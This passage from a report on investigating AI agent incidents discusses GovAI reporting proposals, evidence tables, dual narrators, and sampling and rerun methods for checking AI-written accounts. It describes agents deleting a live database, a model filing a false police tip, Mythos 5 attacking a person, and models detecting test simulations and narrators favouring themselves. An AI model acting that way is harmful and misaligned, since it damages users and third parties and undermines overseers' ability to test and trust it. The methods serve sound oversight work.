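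GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. The false police tip would be a natural candidate for such a report. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of serious enough cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable ways to identify whose agent acted, and checks that developers make the fixes they promise. Together these measures would fill several of the gaps in METR's scope at OpenAI.

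GovAI also proposes piloting "safe harbour" arrangements to protect developers that report early and candidly. This applies the reasoning behind blameless postmortems to whole companies and addresses the problem METR worried about at OpenAI. American aviation has had a similar arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI scheme would need a comparable limit, or a developer could use an early report to escape the consequences of gross carelessness.

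### Making an AI-written account checkable

Few operators will ever have METR in the building. The hotel company can still publish an account that someone else could check, starting with a list that ties each claim to its evidence:

| Claim in the account | Evidence | What the company can state |
|---|---|---|
| The coder deleted the live reservations at step 14 | The delete command and the database server's log | Confirmed |
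| The coder thought it was the test copy | Its reasoning at step 11 | Supported only by the coder's own words |
| A clearer instruction would have prevented it | None in the transcript | Untested until someone reruns the agents |
| No agent copied guests' details elsewhere | A search of the network logs | Not found, with a description of the search |

Claims like the last one often go unchecked because no single log entry can prove that something did not happen. The account should describe which logs the company searched and whether the search could find a known example. To test the search, an engineer could copy a file of invented guest details to an outside server and see whether the search finds it.

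The account should also name the model that wrote it, including the version, and include the prompt, the records the model received and the number of drafts. The choice of model can change the finding, as Anthropic saw when some of its models judged the same reasoning biased far more often than others did. Publishing the prompt lets readers see whether the company asked "What happened?" or "Explain how the agent ignored its instructions." The number of drafts matters because a company could ask for ten and publish the one most favorable to itself.

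Before the narrator starts, someone should replace the names of the models and people with neutral labels such as "Participant 1". This makes it harder for the narrator to favour itself, its developer or the company paying for the account. The labels are an imperfect disguise, since a model may still process its own writing differently. The company can also repeat the task with the labels swapped and check whether the narrator blames a different participant.

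A second narrator, from another developer, should receive the original records but not the first account, because an earlier suspicion can mislead even a capable auditor. A person can then check the places where the two accounts differ. The overlap can also be used to estimate roughly how many events both missed. Suppose the first narrator lists 40 important events in a long run and the second lists 30, with 24 on both lists. The second found 24 of the first's 40, or 60%. If it found 60% of all the important events, there were about 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both.

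That estimate assumes that the narrators miss events independently. They will probably miss some of the same obscure events, so the true number is likely higher. An estimate of four missing events is already a good reason to go back to the record.

### How much sixty correct claims prove

A person also has to read some of the evidence. Suppose a model writes a long account containing 1,000 separate claims, and a person picks 60 at random, checks them against the log and finds no errors. If a share *p* of all the claims is wrong, the chance of getting 60 correct ones in a row is about

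(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

With *p* at 5%, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. An error rate much above 5% would therefore probably have been noticed, but a rate of about 5% is just compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level. In an account of 1,000 claims, a 5% error rate would mean about 50 wrong claims.

The true error rate may well be zero. The check only sets a rough upper limit, which is about 3/*n* if a sample of *n* claims contains no errors. To lower the limit to 1%, the person would need to check about 300 claims and find no errors. If one of the original 60 had been wrong, the limit would be nearly 8%.

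Random sampling also gives every claim the same chance of being checked, though some matter far more than others. If ten of the 1,000 claims determine who gets the blame, a random sample of 60 is more likely than not to miss all of them. A person should check all ten and use the random sample for the rest. In the hotel case, that person would check every statement about the credential, the guess and the deletion before any statement about how long the checker took.

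Checking an account's claims never reveals what it omits, however large the sample. An account that leaves out the credential could pass with all 1,000 claims correct, so the person also has to sample entries from the record and look for them in the account. Those entries should include records from before the run, because the transcript doesn't contain the decision to issue the broad credential.

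### Testing the causal claims

A log is a poor check on any sentence with "because" in it. Testing such a claim requires reruns like the ones AISI and Anthropic did with Mythos 5. The hotel's engineer should write down the expected result before starting. Trying an edit of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as a note about the format of the bookings, also helps. If that edit changes the agent's behaviour as much as adding the word "test" does, the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of the missing word.

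The method may become harder to use as models get better at detecting simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident for this reason. In 89% of its runs on their simulated challenges, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. If such a model behaves well in a rerun, an investigator cannot tell whether the edit worked or the model detected the simulation.

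Bad behaviour in a rerun is easier to interpret, though not conclusive. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way while attacking a real person. If Model A empties a database clearly labelled as live and says the database must be fake, the hotel company should keep the agent away from the real database.
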